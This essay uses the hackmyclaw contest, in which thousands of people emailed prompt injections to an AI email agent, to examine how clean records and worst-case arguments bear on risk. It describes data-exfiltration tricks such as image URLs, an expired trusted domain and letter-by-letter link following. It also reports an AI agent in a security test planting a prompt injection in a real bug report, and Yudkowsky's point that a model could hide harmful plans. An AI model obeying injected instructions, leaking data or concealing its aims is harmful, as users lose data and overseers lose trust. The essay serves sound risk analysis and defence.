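# Judging the risk of a failure that has not yet been observed

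## Two ways to judge a failure nobody has seen

People often have to judge how likely a system is to fail in a way that it has never failed before. A regulator may have to do this for a new reactor design, or a household for an old boiler. They can usually draw on two kinds of evidence. A clean record is a known amount of use or testing in which nobody observed the failure. A worst-case argument is a chain of premises about how the system works, leading to the conclusion that a serious failure can happen. The two often support opposite conclusions about the risk, and the methods for weighing them come from epistemology, statistics, reliability engineering and computer security. A small public contest in 2026 produced both kinds of evidence about the same system, and people drew different lessons from the result.

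### The hackmyclaw challenge

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and posted it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as reading mail, running code or browsing. This one, called Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Fiu had access to a file of credentials named secrets.env, and the first person to extract its contents would win a prize. The contest page, hackmyclaw (2026), listed the prize as $1,000 by late February and allowed attempts only by email.

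The contest invited prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model obeys the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says these instructions are typically hidden in a web page that an agent visits or an email that it summarises. It calls the attack particularly dangerous where a model can both reach private data and act on the user's behalf. Fiu could do both. A prompt of about fifteen lines told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email, and Irarrázaval had also told it not to reply without his approval. These were only instructions, and Fiu was still technically able to send the file to a stranger.

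*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. Some senders posed as an OpenClaw administrator or faked a compliance audit, several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one person sent twenty variations in four minutes. By June, more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails without getting the assistant to leak the secret, according to Irarrázaval's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026).

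Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier. The result made him less worried about it, but he still would not trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. In a short comment also titled *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the laboratories' training seems to have made these attacks much harder. He would still advise against deploying an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that an attacker with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

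### Reasoning from the record and reasoning from the mechanism

The step from "6,000 emails did not work" to "the next one probably won't either" is inductive. An inductive argument makes its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the classic case: someone has seen a thousand swans, every one of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. (Australia has black ones.)

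Willison's caution draws on a different kind of reasoning, which starts from how the system works. Written out in full, a worst-case argument about Fiu might go like this:

1. Fiu can read the secret file and can send email.
2. Some wording exists that would make the model use those powers as an email tells it to, against its owner's instructions.
3. Some attacker can find that wording and send it.
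4. So some attacker can make Fiu send out the secret.

This is a valid deductive argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* defines a valid argument as one whose form guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises, and philosophers call it "sound" only if all its premises are true. Anyone who accepts the three premises about Fiu therefore has to accept the conclusion, however many emails have been harmless so far.

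How much doubt a conclusion can inherit has an exact answer. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. A theorem that the philosopher Patrick Suppes established in 1966, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

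Suppose a judge is 99% sure of the first premise about Fiu, 90% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third. The uncertainties of 1%, 10% and 30% add up to 41%, so the judge should think the conclusion at least 59% probable. The probability could be higher, because the secret might also get out by a route the argument leaves aside, such as an ordinary bug in OpenClaw. But each doubtful premise the argument needs lowers the minimum, so a long chain of individually plausible steps can end in a conclusion that deserves little confidence.

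The premises mostly come from observation. Anyone can check the first by looking at how Irarrázaval configured the agent, but the second is harder to check. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, treats it as settled that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader replied that the paper behind this claim deals with a different attack and does not prove that prevention is impossible. The reader granted that today's language models take in trusted and untrusted text as one undifferentiated stream, so some confusion between the two may always be possible, but thought other designs could avoid it. If the reader is right, the premise is a generalisation about the models built so far, and is inductive like the claim about swans. Tests in which injections have worked on Opus 4.6 support it better.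 The third premise depends on what attackers have managed in the past, and the contest is evidence against it, since some 2,000 people looked for the wording and none found it.

Induction also requires knowing how the agent handles its mail. How much can be inferred from 6,000 past emails about the next one depends on whether the emails were alike in the respects that matter, which the count alone doesn't show. At first Fiu read emails in batches, and Irarrázaval noticed that when a batch opened with a few crude attacks, the agent grew more suspicious of everything after them. It was therefore much warier of a subtle attack in the middle of such a batch than it would have been in an ordinary inbox. He then changed the setup so that the agent processed each email in a fresh context, without the others in view.

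Philosophers disagree about where the line between deduction and induction runs, or whether a sharp line exists. On one popular account the difference lies in what the arguer intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same words can then be a deductive argument when one person says them and an inductive one when another does. It recommends asking how well the premises support the conclusion instead of sorting arguments into two kinds. The labels are still useful for judging risk because they help a judge find an argument's weak point. In a worst-case argument it is usually a premise, and in an argument from a clean record it is usually the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones.

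The argument about Fiu leads to the conclusion that a leak can happen, but it doesn't indicate whether to expect one in every ten emails or one in every ten million. Estimating that rate requires some kind of record.

### Exposure, base rates and reference classes

The size of a clean record is the number of times the failure could have happened, called its exposure. For hackmyclaw, the obvious figure is 6,000 emails. Even if every email counts in full, a leak rate as high as about one in 2,000 is compatible with that record at 95% confidence.

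But not every email should count in full. Some were congratulations on reaching the top of Hacker News. Irarrázaval reported in February that after a few hundred attacks the agent began to skip emails, remarking that they looked like more prompt injection, and that he had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory file that the volume of mail suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant can't be injected by emails it doesn't read, so we learn little from the skipped emails about how safe an assistant is when it does its job.

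Exposure also depends on the kind of failure. Fiu was told not to reply to emails because replies cost too much, and most senders wrote once without learning how their attempt had gone. Irarrázaval thought that an exchange of twenty emails, in which the attacker probes the agent and builds rapport, would be more dangerous than twenty separate attempts. The contest gave Fiu very little exposure to attacks of that kind, regardless of the total number of attempts.

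A judge who finds the record of one system too thin can look at similar systems. The set of cases the judge chooses is the reference class, and the base rate is how often an event occurs in it. The choice of class can decide the answer. Anthropic published several prompt-injection tests of Opus 4.6, the model inside Fiu, in the same month as the contest. In coding tasks no attack succeeded, even when the attacker had 200 attempts at a goal. In web browsing 0.29% of attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. All three tests used the model's extended reasoning mode, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic can add. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use than in the computer-use test, which used a strong attacker and a simplified scenario where the model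 would always encounter the injection. Even after a generous discount, the same model's results differ greatly between coding and computer use.

An email assistant doesn't fit any of these classes exactly. Email is mostly text, as code is, which supports the low figure, but an assistant with access to files and the web can go wrong in more ways than a coding tool can, so the rate may be higher. A judge who quotes a base rate without naming its class leaves out most of the information.

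"AI agents in general" would be an even worse choice. On a benchmark that Schneier discussed in July 2026, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's newer model Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against Luna, a variant of OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Naming the model isn't always specific enough either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but the model was running with protective software that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without the software the rate was 3.7%, so a company that runs the model alone can't rely on the zero.

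### Combining the two

Bayes' rule gives a way to put an initial judgement and a record together. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe.

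Suppose a house has a cellar that may leak. Suppose also that one in five cellars of that age and construction leaks, so the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 4, and that a leaky cellar takes in water in half of all heavy storms. The seller can show that this cellar stayed dry through the last three. A sound cellar would certainly have stayed dry, while a leaky one would have done so with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/8, and the posterior odds are 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, so the probability of a leak falls from 20% to about 3%.

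Now suppose the three storms were only showers, and a leaky cellar lets in water in one shower out of ten. The probability that a leaky cellar stays dry through all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The posterior odds are then about 0.18, a probability of 15%. The seller's record still shows three dry results, but the estimate has barely changed. The buyer has to know something about how cellars leak to tell which calculation applies.

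The same arithmetic explains how Irarrázaval and Willison could read one result differently without either making a mistake. Irarrázaval had started from the idea that injection was easy. If one email in a thousand had been good enough to work, and each was an independent trial, the chance of 6,000 emails without a leak would have been about one in 400. The contest is therefore strong evidence against that idea, at least for this model and this setup. Willison had in mind an agent that resists ordinary attempts but fails against a better one. Such an agent would very probably have leaked nothing in the contest, as would an agent that nobody can break. The likelihood ratio for his hypothesis is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change.

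Before saying what the evidence supports about a failure that nobody has seen, then, a judge has to answer several questions, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Can an argument about how a system works ever outweigh a clean record, and under what conditions?
2. Does the worst-case argument at hand survive testing, premise by premise?
3. Given its exposure, how low a failure rate can the record show?
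4. If the failure had happened, would anyone have noticed it and reported it where the judge can see?
5. Will the past rate hold, especially against attackers who study a defence and change their methods?
6. What should people do while the evidence is still incomplete?
7. What has a long quiet period done to the judgement of those who lived through it?

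## Whether an argument can outweigh a clean record

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that a record can show anything about the future. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he asked why people expect bread to nourish them tomorrow. It always has, but expecting it to do so again assumes that the future will resemble the past in this respect. We can't prove that assumption by logic, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread will turn poisonous overnight. We can't justify it from experience either, because the fact that the future has resembled the past so far is evidence only if we already assume that the pattern will continue.

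Hume's problem of induction is little help in judging a particular risk, because it applies equally to every record. Anyone who cites it against a reactor's safety record also has to explain why they trust past experience when they eat bread. Worst-case arguments face the same problem, since their premises also come mostly from observation.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The example shows that a failure can follow any number of good days. It also shows that the good days and the failure can have the same cause, because the man feeds the chicken in order to eat it. A man who kept the chicken as a pet would have fed it just as regularly. The likelihood ratio of each feeding between the two cases is therefore 1, and even a thousand feedings don't change the odds that the man plans to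 kill the chicken.

Russell chose a case whose ending he knew, so the example doesn't show that the chicken was probably going to die, or that a long clean record is a bad sign. It also doesn't show that reasoning beats experience, because what the chicken lacked was wider experience, such as seeing what had happened to the other chickens on the farm.

The philosopher of science John Norton gives what amounts to a human version of the chicken's reasoning in *Applications of small-e empiricism* (2026). An American man of 20 can expect to live about another 20,319 days. If he concludes every morning that he will survive the day, he will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Norton uses the case to argue that a fallible inference can still be a good one, and that it would be foolish to treat every day as the last. The chicken reasons in the same way and is also wrong only once, but the man's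 conclusion is supported by mortality statistics. His chance of dying within the year is about 1 in 810 and changes little from day to day, whereas a farm chicken is killed when it is big enough to eat.

### A fraud that has always paid out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote a longer version of the chicken's problem in 2024. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* presents a dialogue in which a spokesperson is selling shares in Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. (A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones.) Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The spokesperson calls it "empirical" to expect the same again, and dismisses any other forecast as theorising about the hidden motives of the fund's manager, Bernie Bankman.

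A character called the Epistemologist replies that past payouts differ from future payouts, and that nobody has observed the link between them. Bankman may be investing well and earning 20% a year, which compounds to 144% of the original investment in two years, or he may be passing on new investors' money. Both theories fit every payout so far, so anyone who extrapolates from the payouts has already assumed the first.

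A Scientist in the dialogue still feels that simple extrapolation must be less theoretical. The Epistemologist asks whether the returns will then continue until the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, because they would stop after a nuclear war, for example, and so admits to applying the record only within a certain context. Choosing that context also takes a theory, and someone else could limit the same record to the period when a fraudster is still collecting money. Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century and know nothing else that bears on the matter, so they should expect the same value next year. But people know much else that bears on Bankman's fund, including how hard it is to earn 20% every year without fail.

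The logic is sound, but the record still counts as evidence. Suppose nine in ten funds that advertise such returns are frauds. If frauds never missed a payment, ten years of payouts would leave a judge 90% sure that this fund is a fraud. But frauds do collapse, and if one in five did so each year, only about 11% would last ten years. The same payouts would then lower the judge's estimate to about 49%. How much the record counts depends on how likely a fraud would be to have collapsed by now.

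Yudkowsky is arguing against the idea that AI models' good behaviour so far shows that much more capable ones will behave well. A model too weak to plan any harm would behave well, and so would one clever enough to hide its plans. Several readers called this a caricature of the other side. One reviewer looked for anyone who had seriously argued that AI is safe because it has not killed anybody yet, and found no one. Another reader offered *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, as an example. The reviewer answered that the essay does engage with Yudkowsky's theory. It argues that if AI models had alien drives under a friendly surface, their misbehaviour should look alien, but that it looks mostly human. That argument may be wrong, since an alien that wanted to persuade people would speak to them in human terms, but pointing out that the drives are hidden doesn't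 answer it.

Other readers objected that a real empiricist would also check normal investment returns and the history of fraud, and would quickly spot Bankman's scheme. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that somebody still has to decide whether to compare Bankman with his own past or with everyone who has ever offered such a deal. That choice is easy for a suspicious fund because history contains many frauds, but it is harder for AI because there have been no superhuman machines. One reader added that far more machine-learning experts doubt AI doom than economists believe in Ponzi schemes. The dialogue establishes that drawing conclusions from a record requires a theory. But readers can be confident about how Bankman's story ends because they already know about Ponzi schemes, and nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

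### Estimates with no reference class and no theory

Yudkowsky accepts forecasts from similar cases only if there is a single defensible reference class and the new case resembles its members as closely as they resemble one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that extinction caused by AI fails any such test, and they use this to argue against the people who warn of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction, deduction or personal judgement.

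Inductive estimates work well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where the figure might move by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison. They are less reliable in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, and a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

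A deductive estimate needs a trustworthy model of how the event comes about, and AI can be compared with asteroids on this point. Nobody has seen an asteroid wreck civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend that curve to impacts that nobody has witnessed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

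The asteroid also shows how an argument can outweigh a clean record. Suppose the curve implied one such impact every 500,000 years. The chance of getting through 5,000 years of written history without one would be 99%, so the clean record would give almost no reason to lower the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent of the curve for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it equals the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much more tenuous than asteroid modelling, and it does not address the risk of losing control.

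That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the chart.

Track records can't settle which forecaster is right about a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events they forecast have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second forecaster errs on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.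 Someone could therefore call one-in-a-million risks 1% for a whole career without anyone noticing from their scores.

Forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, for example by calling a risk "negligible", a word that readers take to mean very different things. Numbers also let readers see when somebody changes their mind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in geopolitics, where forecasters have past wars to learn from and soon find out whether they were right.

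*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that waiting won't help. Another quiet year fits the theory that AI is safe and the theory that it is deadly about equally well, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Dramatic events may not help either. If a new model finds many unknown security holes, one observer may conclude that AI is getting out of hand, while another may expect the scare to lead to regulation that makes AI safer.

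A thousand years without a catastrophe would be evidence against some theories of AI risk, though the essay claims they would change nothing. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of a thousand years without one would be about 1 in 23,000, so anyone who held that theory should drop it after such a record. The record would be uninformative only if the danger begins later, say when models pass some level of ability. Anyone weighing a clean record must therefore ask when the failure is supposed to become possible.

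### Whether uncertainty favours safety

A risk can be serious even if neither side can justify a number for it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should take the plunge.

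Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it will do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want doesn't bring the chance that they kill everyone down to 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and anybody can lengthen the list. Base rates don't help much either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older species died out every time, which suggests 100%.

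His other example is closer to the problem of clean records. Early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had yet studied whether it did. A lack of evidence is not a clean record if nobody has looked, and it gives no information about the risk.

Alexander's alternative is less convincing. He proposes giving a statement 50% when you are totally uncertain about it. Applying this rule to "the ship is hostile", "the ship is empty" and "the crew want to trade" gives a total of 150%. Alexander could reply that someone who sees that these statements exclude one another isn't totally uncertain. But then each statement's probability depends on how finely someone has divided up the possibilities, which is his own complaint about long lists of scenarios. Norton objects more generally that if the evidence favours none of a hundred outcomes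 and a judge gives each about 1%, the judge ends up 99% sure that the answer is among the first ninety-nine. That confidence comes from the arithmetic, since the judge still knows nothing about the outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its simple form. They want policies that would help across a range of possible risks. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if all such forecasts are unreliable. They hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but this is a political principle and doesn't reduce the risk.

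### What licenses an inference from past cases

All these disputes are about when past cases are a guide to new ones. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), Norton argues that no universal rule of induction exists. In his view, facts about the subject at hand justify an inference from past cases, and a reasoner controls the risk of error by checking those facts.

Norton starts with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists rely on the first after testing a few samples because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature. The second is weak because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures, and testing more samples of one candle would not make it reliable.

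*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (2021) describes such background facts as licences. They give a reason to believe that the observed sample is representative, but later discoveries can invalidate them. Norton applies the same standard to probabilities. Using them requires support from something in the situation, such as a physical theory or a random draw from a population, and ignorance doesn't provide that support.

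Hume would ask how anyone knows that elements are uniform. Norton says this knowledge rests on further inductions, which are justified by further facts, and that the resulting circularity is harmless in a mature science. Not every philosopher accepts this answer, but the dispute hardly matters for judging a risk, because both sides already accept chemistry and arithmetic and are arguing about one fund or one machine. They can ask the narrower, factual question of what keeps the failure rate constant in that case.

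### A bracket, a timer and an inbox

Suppose two brackets of the same shape, one steel and one aluminium, have each carried ten million loads without cracking. Many steels have a fatigue limit, a level of stress below which repeated loading does practically no damage. If the loads have kept the stress below that limit, the steel bracket is about as strong as when it was new, and an engineer can expect the next million loads to go like the last million. That expectation depends on the steel's fatigue limit and on conditions at the site: nobody puts heavier loads on the machine, and the bracket doesn't rust.

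Aluminium alloys generally have no fatigue limit, meaning a stress below which repeated loading never breaks them. Tiny cracks can grow a little with each load, so a bracket that has survived ten million loads has used up part of its life. If similar brackets in a test rig broke at around eleven million, the engineer should replace this one now. Every entry in the clean record can be correct and the argument from the mechanism still outweighs it, because each load the bracket survives brings it closer to breaking.

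Software doesn't wear out. An ordinary program that starts from the same state and receives the same input will do the same thing, so its failure rate stays constant as long as its states and inputs stay within the range the record covers. If a controller counts hundredths of a second since it was switched on, and the largest count it can store is 2,147,483,647, the count will reach that value after about 248.6 days and then jump to a negative number, which makes the controller shut down. A thousand of these controllers could run for ten years without this failure if their owners restarted them every month. Those 10,000 controller-years of clean record are a good guide to the next month for anyone who keeps restarting, but a controller that nobody restarts will fail in its ninth month. An owner can learn which situation they are in by reading the code, but not by collecting more years of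 the same record.

Predicting how an AI agent will handle email requires more facts than predicting the melting point of bismuth, which is fixed by its chemistry. In the hackmyclaw contest, the agent Fiu leaked nothing in 6,000 emails. To expect the same of the next 6,000, its owner would need the model, its instructions and its powers to stay the same, and the owner can check most of that. But the setup changed even during the contest, when Irarrázaval stopped feeding the agent its mail in batches. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an email that fails once may work when someone sends it again. The owner would also need future senders to resemble past ones, which is the hardest condition to secure because nothing about Fiu stops attackers from becoming more skilled than they were in February 2026.

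An argument about how a system works can therefore outweigh a clean record, however long, if it shows either that the record would have looked the same whether or not the failure was coming, as with the chicken, or that something preventing the failure is about to stop, as when the owner gives up restarting the controller. In both situations the argument needs evidence of its own, which the engineer could get from a test rig and the owner from reading the code.

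### When "AI is different" is a fair reply

Critics of AI-risk arguments complain that proponents can dismiss any base rate by saying "AI is different". If someone points out that earlier technologies took decades to spread, or that no invention has wiped out humanity, proponents reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around whatever held the others back. Since that system doesn't exist yet, they can change its description to suit the argument, and they can discount the behaviour of present models because those aren't intelligent enough. No observation could then lower the estimated risk, a problem that security claims often share. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

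The comparison with historians does not hold for every prediction. Some predictions are much easier than explaining a historical event, and predicting when the controller will shut down takes only division. The main complaint is serious, but it applies only to some uses of "this case is different". On Norton's view, a base rate applies to a new case when the facts behind it still hold there. The phrase is therefore a fair reply from someone who names the fact the old rate depended on and gives evidence that the new case lacks it.

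The argument "Fiu is different from a spam filter, because it can send email" passes easily, since anyone can check Fiu's permissions. It is also fair to say that the history of electricity can't show whether AI will take over most intellectual work, because electric motors replaced muscle and couldn't write a legal brief, while AI models already do some intellectual work. "A superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle" doesn't pass until somebody names the obstacle and explains how a superintelligence would get around it.

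Showing that the harmless record of earlier inventions doesn't cover AI only removes an estimate based on that record. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, which still takes an argument whose premises survive testing. Someone who calls AI just another technology needs the same kind of evidence. They would have to say what stopped earlier inventions from killing everyone, perhaps that people could always switch them off, and show that this will still be true of AI.

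## How to test a worst-case argument

The weak point of a worst-case argument is easier to find once someone has written the argument out as numbered premises. In ordinary prose a doubtful assumption can slip by between two solid ones. The judge can then grade each premise by the best evidence for it:

- Conceivable: nothing known rules it out, but nobody has made it happen.
- Shown in a laboratory: researchers have made it happen in a test built for the purpose.
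- Shown on a deployed product: researchers have made it happen on something that customers use, without harming anyone.
- Seen in real use: it has happened outside any planned demonstration.

These grades describe the evidence and aren't probabilities. Nobody has yet tried to rob a bank that opened this morning, but the bank should still plan for someone trying. A grade also applies to only one system at one time, so a flaw that researchers showed in last year's version of a product is weaker evidence about this year's. After grading, the judge looks for the weakest premise, because more evidence about it would usually change the conclusion most.

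### The lethal trifecta

A year before commenting on the hackmyclaw result, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three abilities that together make an AI agent unsafe. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads content that an attacker can write, such as incoming email or web pages.
3. The agent can send information to a place the attacker can see.
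4. The model inside the agent sometimes obeys instructions that it finds in the content it reads.
5. So an attacker can make the agent leak private data.

An owner can usually settle the first two by looking at how the agent is set up. The ability to send data is harder to rule out, because an agent can do it without an email account. When software loads an image from a web address, it sends that address to whoever runs the server, and the address can contain stolen text. Salesforce let its agent show images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. Security researchers registered it and received data about sales leads.

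Anthropic's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The assistant spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped it from following such links.

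As evidence for the premise that models follow instructions in the text they read, Willison listed 17 products and features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, on which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the route through which data got out, which left the model's tendency to follow such instructions unchanged.

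That tendency has since weakened. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its coding agent, and in July 2026 the firm made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios. None succeeded against three recent Claude models running in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which actions to allow. In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison first filed it under prompt injection, but a reader pointed out that the model had never obeyed a hidden instruction. Rehberger had tricked it into running code that loaded a malicious file, so the firm's result could be entirely correct and the agent still unsafe.

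### From possible to likely

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a leak is possible. Expecting an expensive leak from a particular agent this year also requires assuming that someone will try to cause one, that an attempt will succeed, and that the loss will be large.

Attempts at prompt injection have occurred in real use. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, targeted other people's coding agents by hiding a prompt injection in a bug report on a real software project. The institute knows of no resulting harm. Because the attacker was an AI model in a test that went wrong, the case is weak evidence of how often thieves try this.

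Researchers have successfully attacked many deployed products. The premise of a large loss has the weakest evidence. Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and in August 2026 he was still only forecasting a disaster. Ordinary thefts of passwords and customer data have often been expensive, which makes the premise easy to believe, but they are a different class of attack.

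Suppose a company gives these figures (invented here) for its email assistant over the coming year:

- 0.9 that the assistant really has all three abilities
- 0.8 that someone then tries to exploit them
- 0.5 that at least one attempt succeeds
- 0.3 that the resulting loss is large

Each figure assumes that everything above it in the list has come true, so the chance of a large loss is the product of all four, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.11. The chance of a leak of any size is the product of the first three, 0.36. Suppes's theorem would not help here because the four uncertainties add up to 1.5, so it guarantees only that the probability is at least zero. Multiplication gives a definite answer because the company has also estimated how likely each premise is if the earlier ones hold.

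The list also shows where to look for more evidence. If an engineer confirms that the assistant has all three abilities, the result rises only from 0.11 to 0.12. If an accountant finds that most leaks would be expensive and raises the last figure to 0.6, the result doubles.

Each independent route to the same failure raises its overall probability. If the company also runs a coding agent and a customer-service agent, each with the same 0.108 chance of a large loss in a year, the three chances sum to about 0.32. This is slightly too high because it counts a year with two losses twice. The exact figure is one minus the chance that all three agents avoid a large loss that year, 1 − 0.892³, or about 0.29. When the probabilities are small, the two methods give almost the same answer.

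A sceptic can abuse this arithmetic by dividing any danger into enough steps to make it look remote, since ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.35 overall. Some of those steps may be the same obstacle under two names, such as "the attacker finds wording that works" and "the model obeys the wording". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid steps that repeat an earlier obstacle and steps that the attack could do without. They also leave a stage undivided when experts know how often it succeeds but not how, because any list of specific methods will leave some out. An alarmist can make a danger look more likely than it is by counting one route several times under different descriptions.

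A subtler mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has four steps and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers pass each step 90% of the time and unskilled ones 10% of the time, so the average for each step is 50%. Multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of success. The true figure is about 33%, because skilled attackers get through all four steps about 66% of the time and unskilled ones almost never do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. Accounting for such links is laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

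### When the argument itself may be flawed

All these calculations take for granted that the argument has the right premises and that nobody has slipped in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when a judge drops that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

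P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. It is the only one of these quantities a risk report can give, because its writers can't account for mistakes they don't know about.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of error.

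The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Ord and colleagues accept that physics may have a lower error rate, but physicists have also made large mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons. They had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded fifteen megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

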